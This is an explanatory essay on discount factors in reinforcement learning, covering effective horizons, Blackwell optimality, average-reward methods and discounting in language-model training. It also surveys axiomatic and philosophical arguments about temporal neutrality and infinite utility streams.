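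Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting for these reasons artificial, because γ is then part of the solution method, not the task. Some tasks have a discount factor of their own, because there is a constant risk that the rewards will stop. For a robot with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down after each step, γ is 0.99. But a single γ is inaccurate if the robot is more likely to break down on the stairs than in the corridor. Some theorists also derive a discount factor from axioms of rational choice.

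### How far ahead does an agent look?

Engineers often describe an agent's patience by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the average number of steps the fragile robot would last.

| γ | Effective horizon | Steps until the weight halves | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.003% | Effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 90% | 61% |

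Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives γ = 0.99 as a typical setting. The effective horizon is then 100 steps, and 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond it. But rewards much further away count for very little. At this setting, the agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 100 in 500 steps.

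These horizons are measured in steps, not seconds. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99. A reward ten seconds away is 100 steps away, so it has a weight of 37 per cent. If engineers make the robot act twenty times a second and keep γ at 0.99, the same reward is 200 steps away and its weight drops to 13 per cent. To keep the same discount rate per second, they would have to raise γ to √0.99, or about 0.995.

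### The robot with two loops

Schneckenreither adapts an example from Sridhar Mahadevan in which a robot starts at a fork and can repeatedly go round either of two loops. Each loop gives a reward at the end: 5 after 5 steps for the printer loop, and 20 after 10 steps for the mail loop. The average reward per step is therefore 1 for the printer loop and 2 for the mail loop.

In ten steps, the robot can go round the printer loop twice, earning 5 at step 5 and 5 at step 10, or round the mail loop once, earning 20 at step 10. So it has to choose between 5 at step 5 and an extra 15 at step 10. It prefers the printer loop if

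5 > 15γ⁵, which means γ < (1/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.803.

After ten steps the robot is back at the fork and faces the same choice. If it repeats one loop forever, its total discounted reward is 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) for the printer loop and 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) for the mail loop.

| γ | Value of printer loop | Value of mail loop | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.83 | Printer |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 | Printer |
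| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | Mail |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 | Mail |

Mahadevan had put the threshold at 0.75, which Schneckenreither corrects.

With γ = 0.8, the robot repeats the printer loop forever, and no trader can exploit it as a money pump. Yet at every tenth step, it has earned half as much as a robot that delivers the mail.

The length of a step also matters. If engineers halve it, so that the loops take 10 and 20 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.896. A robot with γ = 0.85 would then switch from the mail to the printer, even though each loop's duration and reward are unchanged.

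No γ below 1 is high enough for every task. With γ = 0.99, the robot delivers the mail, but if the loops took 150 and 300 steps, it would choose the printer.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

An obvious alternative is to rank policies by their average reward per step in the long run:

g = the limit of (1/T) × E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T goes to infinity

On this measure the mail loop is better, and there is no γ to choose. Every step has the same weight, as temporal neutrality requires. But in an endless task, rewards from any finite stretch of time make no difference to the average. A robot that wasted its first million steps before delivering the mail forever would score as well as one that started at once. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) describes two further technical drawbacks. A tiny change in a policy can change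 its average reward abruptly, which is a problem for methods that improve a policy gradually, and the equation that replaces Bellman's may have several solutions.

In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell studied policies that are optimal for every γ close enough to 1, a stricter standard called Blackwell optimality. A Blackwell optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward and also avoids needless delay. Schneckenreither gives the example of two loops with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 per step, but their discounted values are 2/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²), so only the first is Blackwell optimal. A temporally neutral agent could also prefer the first loop, because its running total is ahead after every odd step and never behind.

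Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell optimal. For the robot with the printer and mail loops, it is the 0.803 we found above. They prove that any task with a finite number of situations and actions has such a threshold below 1. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times unless they are always equal. There are also only finitely many policies that assign one action to each situation, so there is a last crossing before γ reaches 1, and the best policy doesn't change after it.

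They also derive an upper bound on the threshold for tasks whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. A standard discounted algorithm will find a policy with the highest average reward if γ is above this bound. But calculating the bound requires information about the task that a learning agent usually doesn't have. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the threshold varies from task to task, even among tasks of the same kind, and that learning slows down as γ approaches 1. In a small navigation task, they found a threshold of about 0.83, and an agent with a γ near that value learned faster than agents with a higher γ.

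### Is discounting a proper objective?

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting fails as an objective in continuing tasks, which never end or reset, if the agent uses function approximation. An agent with function approximation uses a compact formula, such as a neural network, instead of a table with an entry for every situation, so it can represent only some policies.

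On the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any situation. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every policy, but may not exist otherwise. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms X and Y, which it can't tell apart, so it has to press the same button in both. The left button gives a reward of 3 in X and 0 in Y, and the right button gives 0 in X and 2 in Y. With γ = 0.5, the discounted returns are as follows.

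| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Left is better from X and right is better from Y, so neither policy is optimal. Average reward does rank them because it gives each policy a single number.

We could also get a single number by taking a weighted average of the values from X and Y. Naik and colleagues consider giving all the weight to the situations in which the agent starts, but they object that a long-lived agent may never see those situations again. The natural alternative is to weight each situation by how often the agent is in it. The expected reward at every step is then the policy's average reward g, so the weighted value is

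g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ)

and the policy with the highest average reward wins whatever γ is. In the table, the mean of 4 and 2 is 3, which is 1.5/(1 − 0.5).

Ordinary discounted algorithms choose the action that looks best from the agent's current situation, which does not always maximise average reward. At the fork, for example, a robot with γ = 0.7 still chooses the printer loop.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is too strong as a claim about all discounted learning. Discounted policy-gradient methods improve a policy by small adjustments. Dewanto and Gallagher give their standard objective as the expected discounted return from the agent's starting situations, which is a well-defined quantity to maximise. Separately, Naik and colleagues make a good case that this is the wrong quantity to maximise for a robot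 that will run for years.

Discounting can also serve as an approximation to an undiscounted objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that each update in a discounted policy gradient method is the sum of a step that improves the undiscounted objective and an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. Bringing γ close to 1 therefore keeps the error small, but Naik and colleagues had objected that most algorithms become unstable when γ is that high.

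Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) helped reduce this difficulty in *Reward Centering* by subtracting the average reward from each reward. They consider a three-step loop that gives a reward of 3 once per lap. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three positions are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so an algorithm has to learn a number near 100 for each position before the small differences between them become clear. With the average reward subtracted, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. They found that this improved learning most when γ was close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that the same technique improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

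*Reward Centering* treats average reward as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. This seems the most sensible position for continuing tasks, and it fits how researchers measure success. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that researchers usually report undiscounted totals or averages even when their algorithms maximise discounted returns, and describes discounting as a "crutch". It also notes that few deep-learning algorithms yet maximise average reward directly. γ can still do harm when it is only a setting, since a robot that learns with γ = 0.8 will still choose the printer.

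### Rewards at the end of a response

Most training of language models doesn't face the problem of endless tasks, because every response ends. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Often the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values during such training, uses the same set-up.

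When a language model is trained on its answers, the return is finite without discounting, and discounting each token would greatly reduce the reward for long answers. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for a correct 1,000-token answer would shrink to about 0.00004 at the first token. A 200-token answer that was right one time in seven would have a higher expected return than a 400-token answer that was always right. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) rejects starting with a lower γ and raising it gradually, on the grounds that this would weaken the correctness signal that training depends on.

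With γ = 1, a reward at the end counts in full for every token, so training is neutral about timing within the response. This neutrality applies only within the episode, because the return leaves out everything that happens afterward.

Some algorithms also use a γ when they estimate how much better or worse a token was than expected. Discounting in this estimate can reduce noise, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this γ need not equal the one in the return. So a developer who reports a γ below 1 hasn't necessarily discounted the reward itself.

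### Discounts and penalties for length

Developers often want shorter responses because each token takes time and computing power. Most developers penalise length and leave γ at 1. Among the methods that Yang and colleagues describe, ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response above a length limit, and lowers that limit with each round of training. DAPO deducts more reward the further a response exceeds the limit, and LCPO trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt.

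Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, lowered γ instead. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning. If p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of a successful response, then for γ close to 1 the expected discounted reward is roughly

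p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

When γ is close enough to 1, any difference in accuracy (p) outweighs any difference in the length of successful responses (L). Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful responses.

They tested this on several models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4. The table gives some of their results on maths problems, with accuracy in per cent and average length in tokens.

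| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

Accuracy was similar partly because of how they chose γ. For each model and dataset, they considered only settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest responses. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

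A discount of this kind differs slightly from a fixed penalty per token. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, so discounting gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers short, whereas a per-token penalty does.

### Agents that work over many turns

A language model that works as an agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, calling a tool and reading the result each time. The choice of discount factor is less uniform for these agents. GiGPO, a method for training them, discounts each turn with γ = 0.95. Other researchers argue that any γ below 1 is incompatible with training that compares groups of attempts at the same task.

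*ProCredit* (2026) supports the critics. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed by about 3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points for one with 9 billion and 13 points for one with 35 billion. GiGPO also did better without discounting with the two larger models.

In group-based training, the model makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt gets 0.63 credit, compared with 0.38 for a successful 20-turn attempt. If every attempt succeeds, the shortest will almost always get the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. *ProCredit* calls this a "length tax". It hurt performance most on medium and hard tasks, where the model needed the extra turns.

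This result is compatible with the findings of Ayoub and colleagues, who adjusted γ until accuracy did not drop. GiGPO's developers adopted 0.95 without testing alternatives, and in Blackwell's terms that value was probably too low for the harder tasks.

*VETTA* (2026) uses two discount factors, one applied per turn and the other per generated token. The token-level calculation skips tokens returned by a tool, so reading a long reply doesn't make later rewards count for less. Neither factor depends on elapsed time, so an agent that waits an hour for a program to finish discounts the final reward no more than one that gets its answer immediately.

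## Do axioms of rational choice fix a discount rate?

Engineers choose γ to suit a task and an algorithm. A theorist could instead state axioms that any rational agent's preferences should satisfy, then work out which discount factors they allow. Such axioms could determine both the form of discounting (whether the weights fall exponentially, hyperbolically or in some other way) and the rate (how fast they fall). The known results greatly restrict the form but place almost no restriction on the rate, except that several rule out a rate of exactly zero when the future is endless.

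### Koopmans's axioms

Strotz's proof that only exponential discounters keep to their plans compares an agent's preferences at different moments. Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) uses only an agent's ranking, at one moment, of infinite streams of outcomes. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repairs some technical gaps in his analysis. The repaired version has two main axioms.

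- Initial-trade-off independence: how the agent trades off the first period against the second doesn't depend on what happens later.
- Stationarity: the agent prefers (c, x₁, x₂, …) to (c, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when it prefers (x₁, x₂, …) to (y₁, y₂, …). We can delete a first outcome that two streams share, and move everything else one period earlier, without changing the ranking.

The other axioms are more technical. The agent can rank any two of the streams under consideration, its ranking is transitive and suitably continuous, and the agent cares about the first period. Every stream is exactly as good as some constant one. Outcomes far enough in the future make little difference, a condition Bleichrodt and colleagues call tail robustness.

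They prove that a ranking satisfies all these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that the agent ranks streams by

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

The two main axioms let us write a stream's value as a weighted sum with weights w₁, w₂, w₃, and so on. By stationarity, the weights w₂, w₃, w₄, … must rank streams the same way as w₁, w₂, w₃, …. So w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = w₄/w₃ = …, and this constant ratio is γ.

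The axioms don't fix the ratio γ. An agent can satisfy all of them with γ = 0.999 or with γ = 0.01. In the theorem, γ is unique only in the sense that we can work it out from an agent's preferences.

Koopmans derived impatience, for broad classes of streams, from postulates that included the existence of a best and a worst stream. To see roughly why, suppose that the agent adds up weighted utilities and that improving the first period adds 1 to a stream's value. If γ were 1, improving each of the first n periods would add n, so with a large enough n the improved stream would be worth more than the best one. The weights therefore have to shrink. This reasoning depends on there being no last period.

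Stationarity is also a stronger assumption than it looks, as Schwarz's wine drinker shows. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender 2023) gives a similar example. Suppose someone prefers the menu fish, vegetables, fish to the menu vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity requires her to keep that preference when a fish dinner is added before both menus, even though the menu she prefers would then give her fish two days running.

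### Pitis's seven axioms

Koopmans's agent chooses between streams that are certain. An agent in reinforcement learning chooses actions whose results depend partly on chance and partly on what it does next. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a situation together with a policy that the agent will follow from then on. Pitis assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on how the agent reached the situation, and adds seven axioms:

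1. Asymmetry: if the agent prefers p to q, it doesn't also prefer q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if it doesn't prefer p to q, or q to r, then it doesn't prefer p to r.
3. Independence: if it prefers p to q, it also prefers a gamble between p and r to the same gamble with q in place of p.
4. Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other one is worse.
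5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies are equally good if they would lead to exactly the same course of events.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its later plans in the same way just before it acts as just after, when it doesn't yet know the result.
7. Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value gets as close as we like to that of never switching as n grows.

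The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, which say that the agent acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility U. Pitis proves that when we add axioms 5 and 6, U has to satisfy

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

for every situation s, action a and later policy Π, where s′ is the situation that a leads to. This is like the Bellman equation, but with a discount Γ that can depend on the situation and the action.

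The proof starts from dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's utilities just before and just after the action to rank all gambles over later plans the same way. Two expected utility functions can do this only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiplier is Γ(s, a) and the constant is R(s, a). The argument applies separately to each situation and action, so it does not require the multiplier to be the same for all of them.

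Pitis illustrates this with an agent that will walk along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100 to the agent, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Suppose the plans that include jumps have the values in the table. The last column shows what happens if we keep γ at 0.9 and choose rewards that give the right values for the best plans and for those that delay a jump by one step.

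| Plan | True value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

Each step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Over an endless walk, the discounted rewards add up to −20 and −30 respectively. The model therefore ranks the high path below the middle one, though the agent prefers the high path by 50. Changing γ doesn't help, because with these values the high path's total is 10 below the middle path's for every γ less than 1.

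The problem disappears if Γ can vary. A reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875 for each step on the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5 for each step on the high path, reproduce all the values in the table. The agent's preferences are unusual, but they satisfy all seven axioms.

Γ can even be greater than 1. An agent that has to alternate between two rooms might have Γ = 1.2 when it leaves the first and 0.5 when it leaves the second. Starting from the first room, it gives successive rewards weights of 1, 1.2, 0.6, 0.72, 0.36 and so on. In the first room, it cares more about the next reward than the present one, but the weights fall by 40 per cent every two steps, so they shrink in the long run, as horizon continuity requires.

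Earlier theorists concluded that the discount could never exceed 1 because they assumed that every imaginable sequence of actions has a utility within fixed limits. If the agent could leave the first room over and over without entering the second, each repetition would multiply the value of what followed by 1.2, so that value would eventually exceed any limit. Pitis answers that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences like this one, just as a chess program doesn't need to evaluate playing the same opening move forever.

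Since Γ depends on where the agent is and what it does, it can represent things other than pure time preference, such as the risk of breaking down on the stairs or a view about how much the rest of a walk matters after taking the high path. Pitis's axioms therefore allow more forms of discounting than Koopmans's do, and neither set fixes the discount values.

### Why a fixed γ can still find the best policy

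Pitis also proves a result that is more favourable to standard practice. If an agent satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy, then for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives every action the right value, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. It is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. This formula gave the reward of −2 for a step along the middle path.

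The choice of γ therefore matters little if we can choose the rewards to match. Even with γ = 0, we could give the agent a reward of 80 for jumping from the middle path and 70 for waiting, and it would jump without looking ahead. So we can't learn an agent's γ just by watching it behave optimally, because some reward function would explain the same behaviour with any other γ. However, to write down these rewards we need to know the value of acting optimally, which is usually what we want the agent to find out.

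The match also holds only for the best policy. An agent that never learned to jump, and had to choose between staying on the high path or the middle one, would pick the middle one and get 0 instead of 50. Pitis thinks this matters because an agent with complicated goals may never find the best policy.

### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Many agents serve several objectives or several people, who may not be equally patient. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

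| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent ranks playing today and working from tomorrow first, and playing forever last. But each day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever.

Each objective alone is exponential and perfectly consistent. The trouble comes from adding them, as it did when Ahmed added memories that fade quickly to traits that fade slowly. Pitis shows that it is hard to avoid. Suppose that the combined agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.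 Seen from today, the part of this sum that starts tomorrow is

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

but tomorrow the agent will use w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The two formulas always rank plans in the same way only if γ₁ = γ₂. So no rule for combining objectives can keep the agent dynamically consistent whatever their discount factors are, if its rewards depend only on its current situation and action.

The remedy is to let the rewards depend on history as well. For example, the agent could carry over the weights it gave each objective at the start. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. It has to remember how far each weight has fallen, which Pitis shows takes only one extra number per objective.

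The drawback of consistency here is that after ten steps, play has less than 0.3 per cent of the weight of work. A household robot that served patient Alice and impatient Bob in this way would soon ignore Bob almost entirely, even if he still cared as much as ever about what happened next. Pitis also proposes a method that gives up some consistency to treat people at different times more fairly.

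The conflict disappears if every objective has the same discount factor. Pitis asks whether there is an objectively correct time preference that we could apply to all of them, but leaves the question open. Temporal neutrality is an obvious candidate, but philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to a particular rate.

### Callender's derivation from neutrality

Callender tries to derive exponential discounting from two claims that he thinks defenders of neutrality fail to distinguish. The first, which he calls tensed neutrality, is that it shouldn't matter whether an outcome is past, present or future. The second, which he calls tenseless neutrality, is that the outcome's calendar date shouldn't matter.

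1. If tensed neutrality is true, an agent's preferences between dated outcomes shouldn't change just because the present has moved. This is dynamic consistency.
2. If tenseless neutrality is true, an agent's preferences shouldn't change when we move the outcomes and the present together along the calendar. This is time invariance.
3. Dynamic consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, as Halevy proved.
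4. Stationarity, combined with the usual axioms for a well-behaved utility function, implies exponential discounting.

Like Koopmans's axioms, the argument does not determine the discount rate, because every agent with a constant exponential rate passes both tests, including an agent with a rate of zero.

Callender calls the stronger version of neutrality, which would rule out discounting, Strict Temporal Neutrality. His formula for it compares two outcomes on the same date, and any exponential discounter would satisfy it because the shared weight cancels out. But he explains that the temporal relationship between the two outcomes shouldn't matter. If so, delaying only one of them shouldn't change the agent's preference. A discounter fails this test because it would be indifferent between two equally good rewards today, but not if one of them came tomorrow.

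Callender doubts both of his premises. People's tastes change, and he sees nothing irrational in having once preferred chocolate ice cream and now preferring coffee. Calendar dates also often seem to matter, because of anniversaries, wars and financial crises. He finds it unpromising to restrict the argument to pure time preferences. He is more sympathetic to the philosopher Katie Steele's suggestion that we count a date's importance as part of the outcome's utility and use the discount function only for distance from the present.

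There is also a gap between Callender's premises and his conclusion. He says that neutralists oppose giving an outcome extra value for being near the present, but an agent that cares twice as much about today's pain as about tomorrow's does this. Tensed neutrality implies dynamic consistency, which is a much weaker condition. Taken literally, tensed neutrality seems to rule out every discount rate except zero.

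### Greene's defence of zero

Preston Greene raises a similar objection to an earlier version of the argument, from Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. In that paper, Callender sets out what he considers the best case for exponential discounting. It supports time invariance with the claim that mere location in time is an arbitrary ground for preference, and dynamic consistency with the threat of exploitation. Callender rejects this case and concludes that other forms of discounting are often rational.

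In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene imagines someone who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow, mainly because it comes sooner, but would choose two cookies in eight days over one in seven. Neutralists, including Greene, object to the first choice because she gives up pleasure just to have it sooner. Many social scientists accept that choice on its own but think it conflicts with the second. Permissivists, such as Callender, object to neither the first choice nor the combination.

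Greene argues that Callender can't use Rawls and Sidgwick to support exponential discounting, because they thought the discount rate should be zero. He compares this to using an anarchist's argument that all taxation is theft as a reason to prefer a flat tax to a progressive one. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a tax of zero is flat and an agent that never discounts satisfies time invariance. Callender's logic is therefore fine. But anyone who accepts the neutralist's reason for time invariance must also reject every positive rate, so the argument can't justify discounting well-being at 3 per cent a year, as an economist might want to do.

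Callender's own objection is that the argument applies only to pure time preferences, which he thinks nobody has, because ageing, the prospect of death and even the physics of entropy always give people other reasons to care about timing. To find someone with a pure time preference, we would have to imagine a world so unlike ours that we could learn little from it about how to discount here.

Greene replies that a bad reason is still bad when it comes with good ones. Suppose someone prefers a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to give him food poisoning. The low price doesn't make the risk of food poisoning a sensible reason. Likewise, the cookie eater may have several reasons to take one cookie now, and we can still ask whether nearness in time should be one of them. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*,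 also denies that the ban on arbitrary preferences applies only to pure preferences.

Greene seems right. His reply is even easier to apply to a reinforcement learning agent that maximises a discounted return, because we can read the effect of delay directly from its discount factor γ, whatever other reasons it has to prefer earlier rewards.

Despite their dispute, neither Greene nor Callender thinks rationality requires people to discount exponentially at a positive rate. Greene accepts that if nearness is a legitimate reason for a preference, and different agents may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one agent should always give nearness the same weight. He thinks the choice is between zero discounting and permissivism, and that it depends on whether we can ever criticise the content of a preference. If we can, he thinks near bias is an obvious candidate for criticism,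 because a near-biased person chooses a life that is worse by her own standards. Callender doesn't think the charge of arbitrariness establishes how real people should discount.

In a footnote, Greene makes one small exception for an agent that lives forever, which might need a very slight near bias because of what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If saving longer always makes the eventual splurge bigger, a neutral agent that lives forever always does better to wait, so it never spends anything. Lattimore and Hutter's example, in which the reward for stopping keeps rising, presents a similar problem. A neutral agent has no best plan there, because stopping one step later would always be better.

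### Equal treatment in an endless future

Undiscounted totals can't rank streams that add up to infinity, so a neutralist might look for another way to score streams that still treats all times equally. Economists have studied this problem for streams in which each number is one generation's well-being, but the mathematics is the same if each number is an agent's reward at one future step.

There are two natural conditions. According to the Pareto condition, a stream gets better if one step improves and none gets worse. According to anonymity, rearranging the rewards among the steps makes no difference. If we allow every possible rearrangement, these conditions contradict each other at once. Consider

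- A = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- B = 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

B is better than A by the Pareto condition, because it is better at the first step and the same at every other step. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so we can rearrange A to get B, and by anonymity they are equally good. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* therefore distinguishes this strong form of anonymity from a weaker one, which allows only rearrangements of finitely many steps.

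No scoring rule can satisfy even the weaker form, finite anonymity, together with the Pareto condition and continuity. Economists credit this theorem to Diamond (1965), whose *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* explored how much impatience different sets of axioms imply. One kind of continuity requires that changes far enough in the future make little difference to the score. By anonymity, a stream with a reward of 1 at step n and 0 everywhere else has the same score for every n, because we can swap step n with step 1. By continuity, that score must approach the score of the all-zero stream as n grows. The two scores must therefore be equal, so a reward of 1 at the first step adds nothing to the score, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

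The same stream shows why Pitis's axioms exclude an agent that is neutral about an endless future. Suppose the agent can wait any number of steps and then collect a reward of 1. It values collecting the reward at 1 however long it waits, but it values waiting forever at 0, so it violates horizon continuity. It violates tail robustness for a similar reason. A neutralist can fairly object that these axioms beg the question, since assuming that the distant future makes little difference is almost the same as assuming that we should discount it.

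That reply fails because the impossibility remains without any continuity axiom. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proves that no rule that gives each stream a number can satisfy both the Pareto condition and finite anonymity.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and assign one to each step.
2. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a reward of 1 at every step whose fraction is less than r, and 0 elsewhere. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to 1.
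3. By the Pareto condition, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.
4. If s is greater than r, then x(s) has endlessly many more 1s than x(r). After we swap two steps of y(r) if necessary, x(s) is at least as good at every step and better at some. So x(s) has a higher score than y(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.
5. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for every r.

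### Ranking streams without scoring them

Basu and Mitra's theorem is about numerical scores, so a neutral agent could try to rank streams without scoring them. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, after some step, its running total is never lower. The criterion satisfies both the Pareto condition and finite anonymity. It ranks a reward of 2 at every step above a reward of 1, and it ranks B above A because B's running total is always higher by 1.

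The drawback is that it can't compare every pair of streams. Consider

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in stream C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward in stream D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Running total of D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

If the pattern continues, the lead changes at every step, so the criterion neither ranks one stream above the other nor ranks them as equal. A discounter prefers C for any γ below 1, though at γ = 0.99 the difference is only about 0.005. According to the HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, Koopmans suggested discounting partly because it gives a complete ranking.

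We can't fix this with a numerical score. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no such score agrees with the overtaking criterion wherever the criterion gives an answer. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, where most algorithms estimate a number for each situation or action.

The criterion also allows extreme sacrifices. An agent would give up 1,000 units now to gain 0.001 at every later step, because it would be ahead after a million steps. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* treats such trades as an ethical argument for discounting, and claims that counting every generation equally means no single generation counts. That is true of a long-run average, which ignores any finite stretch of time, but not of overtaking, where a single reward at a single step is enough for B to beat A.

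Blackwell optimality is often a better remedy in practice. In a finite task, it always identifies a best policy without committing the agent to a particular discount rate. Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem has no such policy, because the reward for stopping differs at every step, which gives the task infinitely many states. The best time to stop keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

### What survives in a finite future?

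If the agent's goal covers only a fixed number of steps, all of these problems disappear. The undiscounted total is finite, ranks every pair of streams, and satisfies the Pareto condition, anonymity and continuity. Pitis proves that an undiscounted agent's preferences satisfy all seven of his axioms if its task eventually ends. In the stopping problem, the best choice is to stop at the last step.

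So for an agent with a finite future, neutrality is as coherent as discounting. But it isn't required, because an agent with γ = 0.9 also satisfies Pitis's axioms. To fix the rate, we have to add anonymity as an axiom. If the agent must be indifferent between a reward of 1 now and the same reward one step later, with nothing else in either step, then γ must equal 1. But anonymity is temporal neutrality written as an axiom, so anyone who doubts that rationality requires neutrality will doubt the axiom too.

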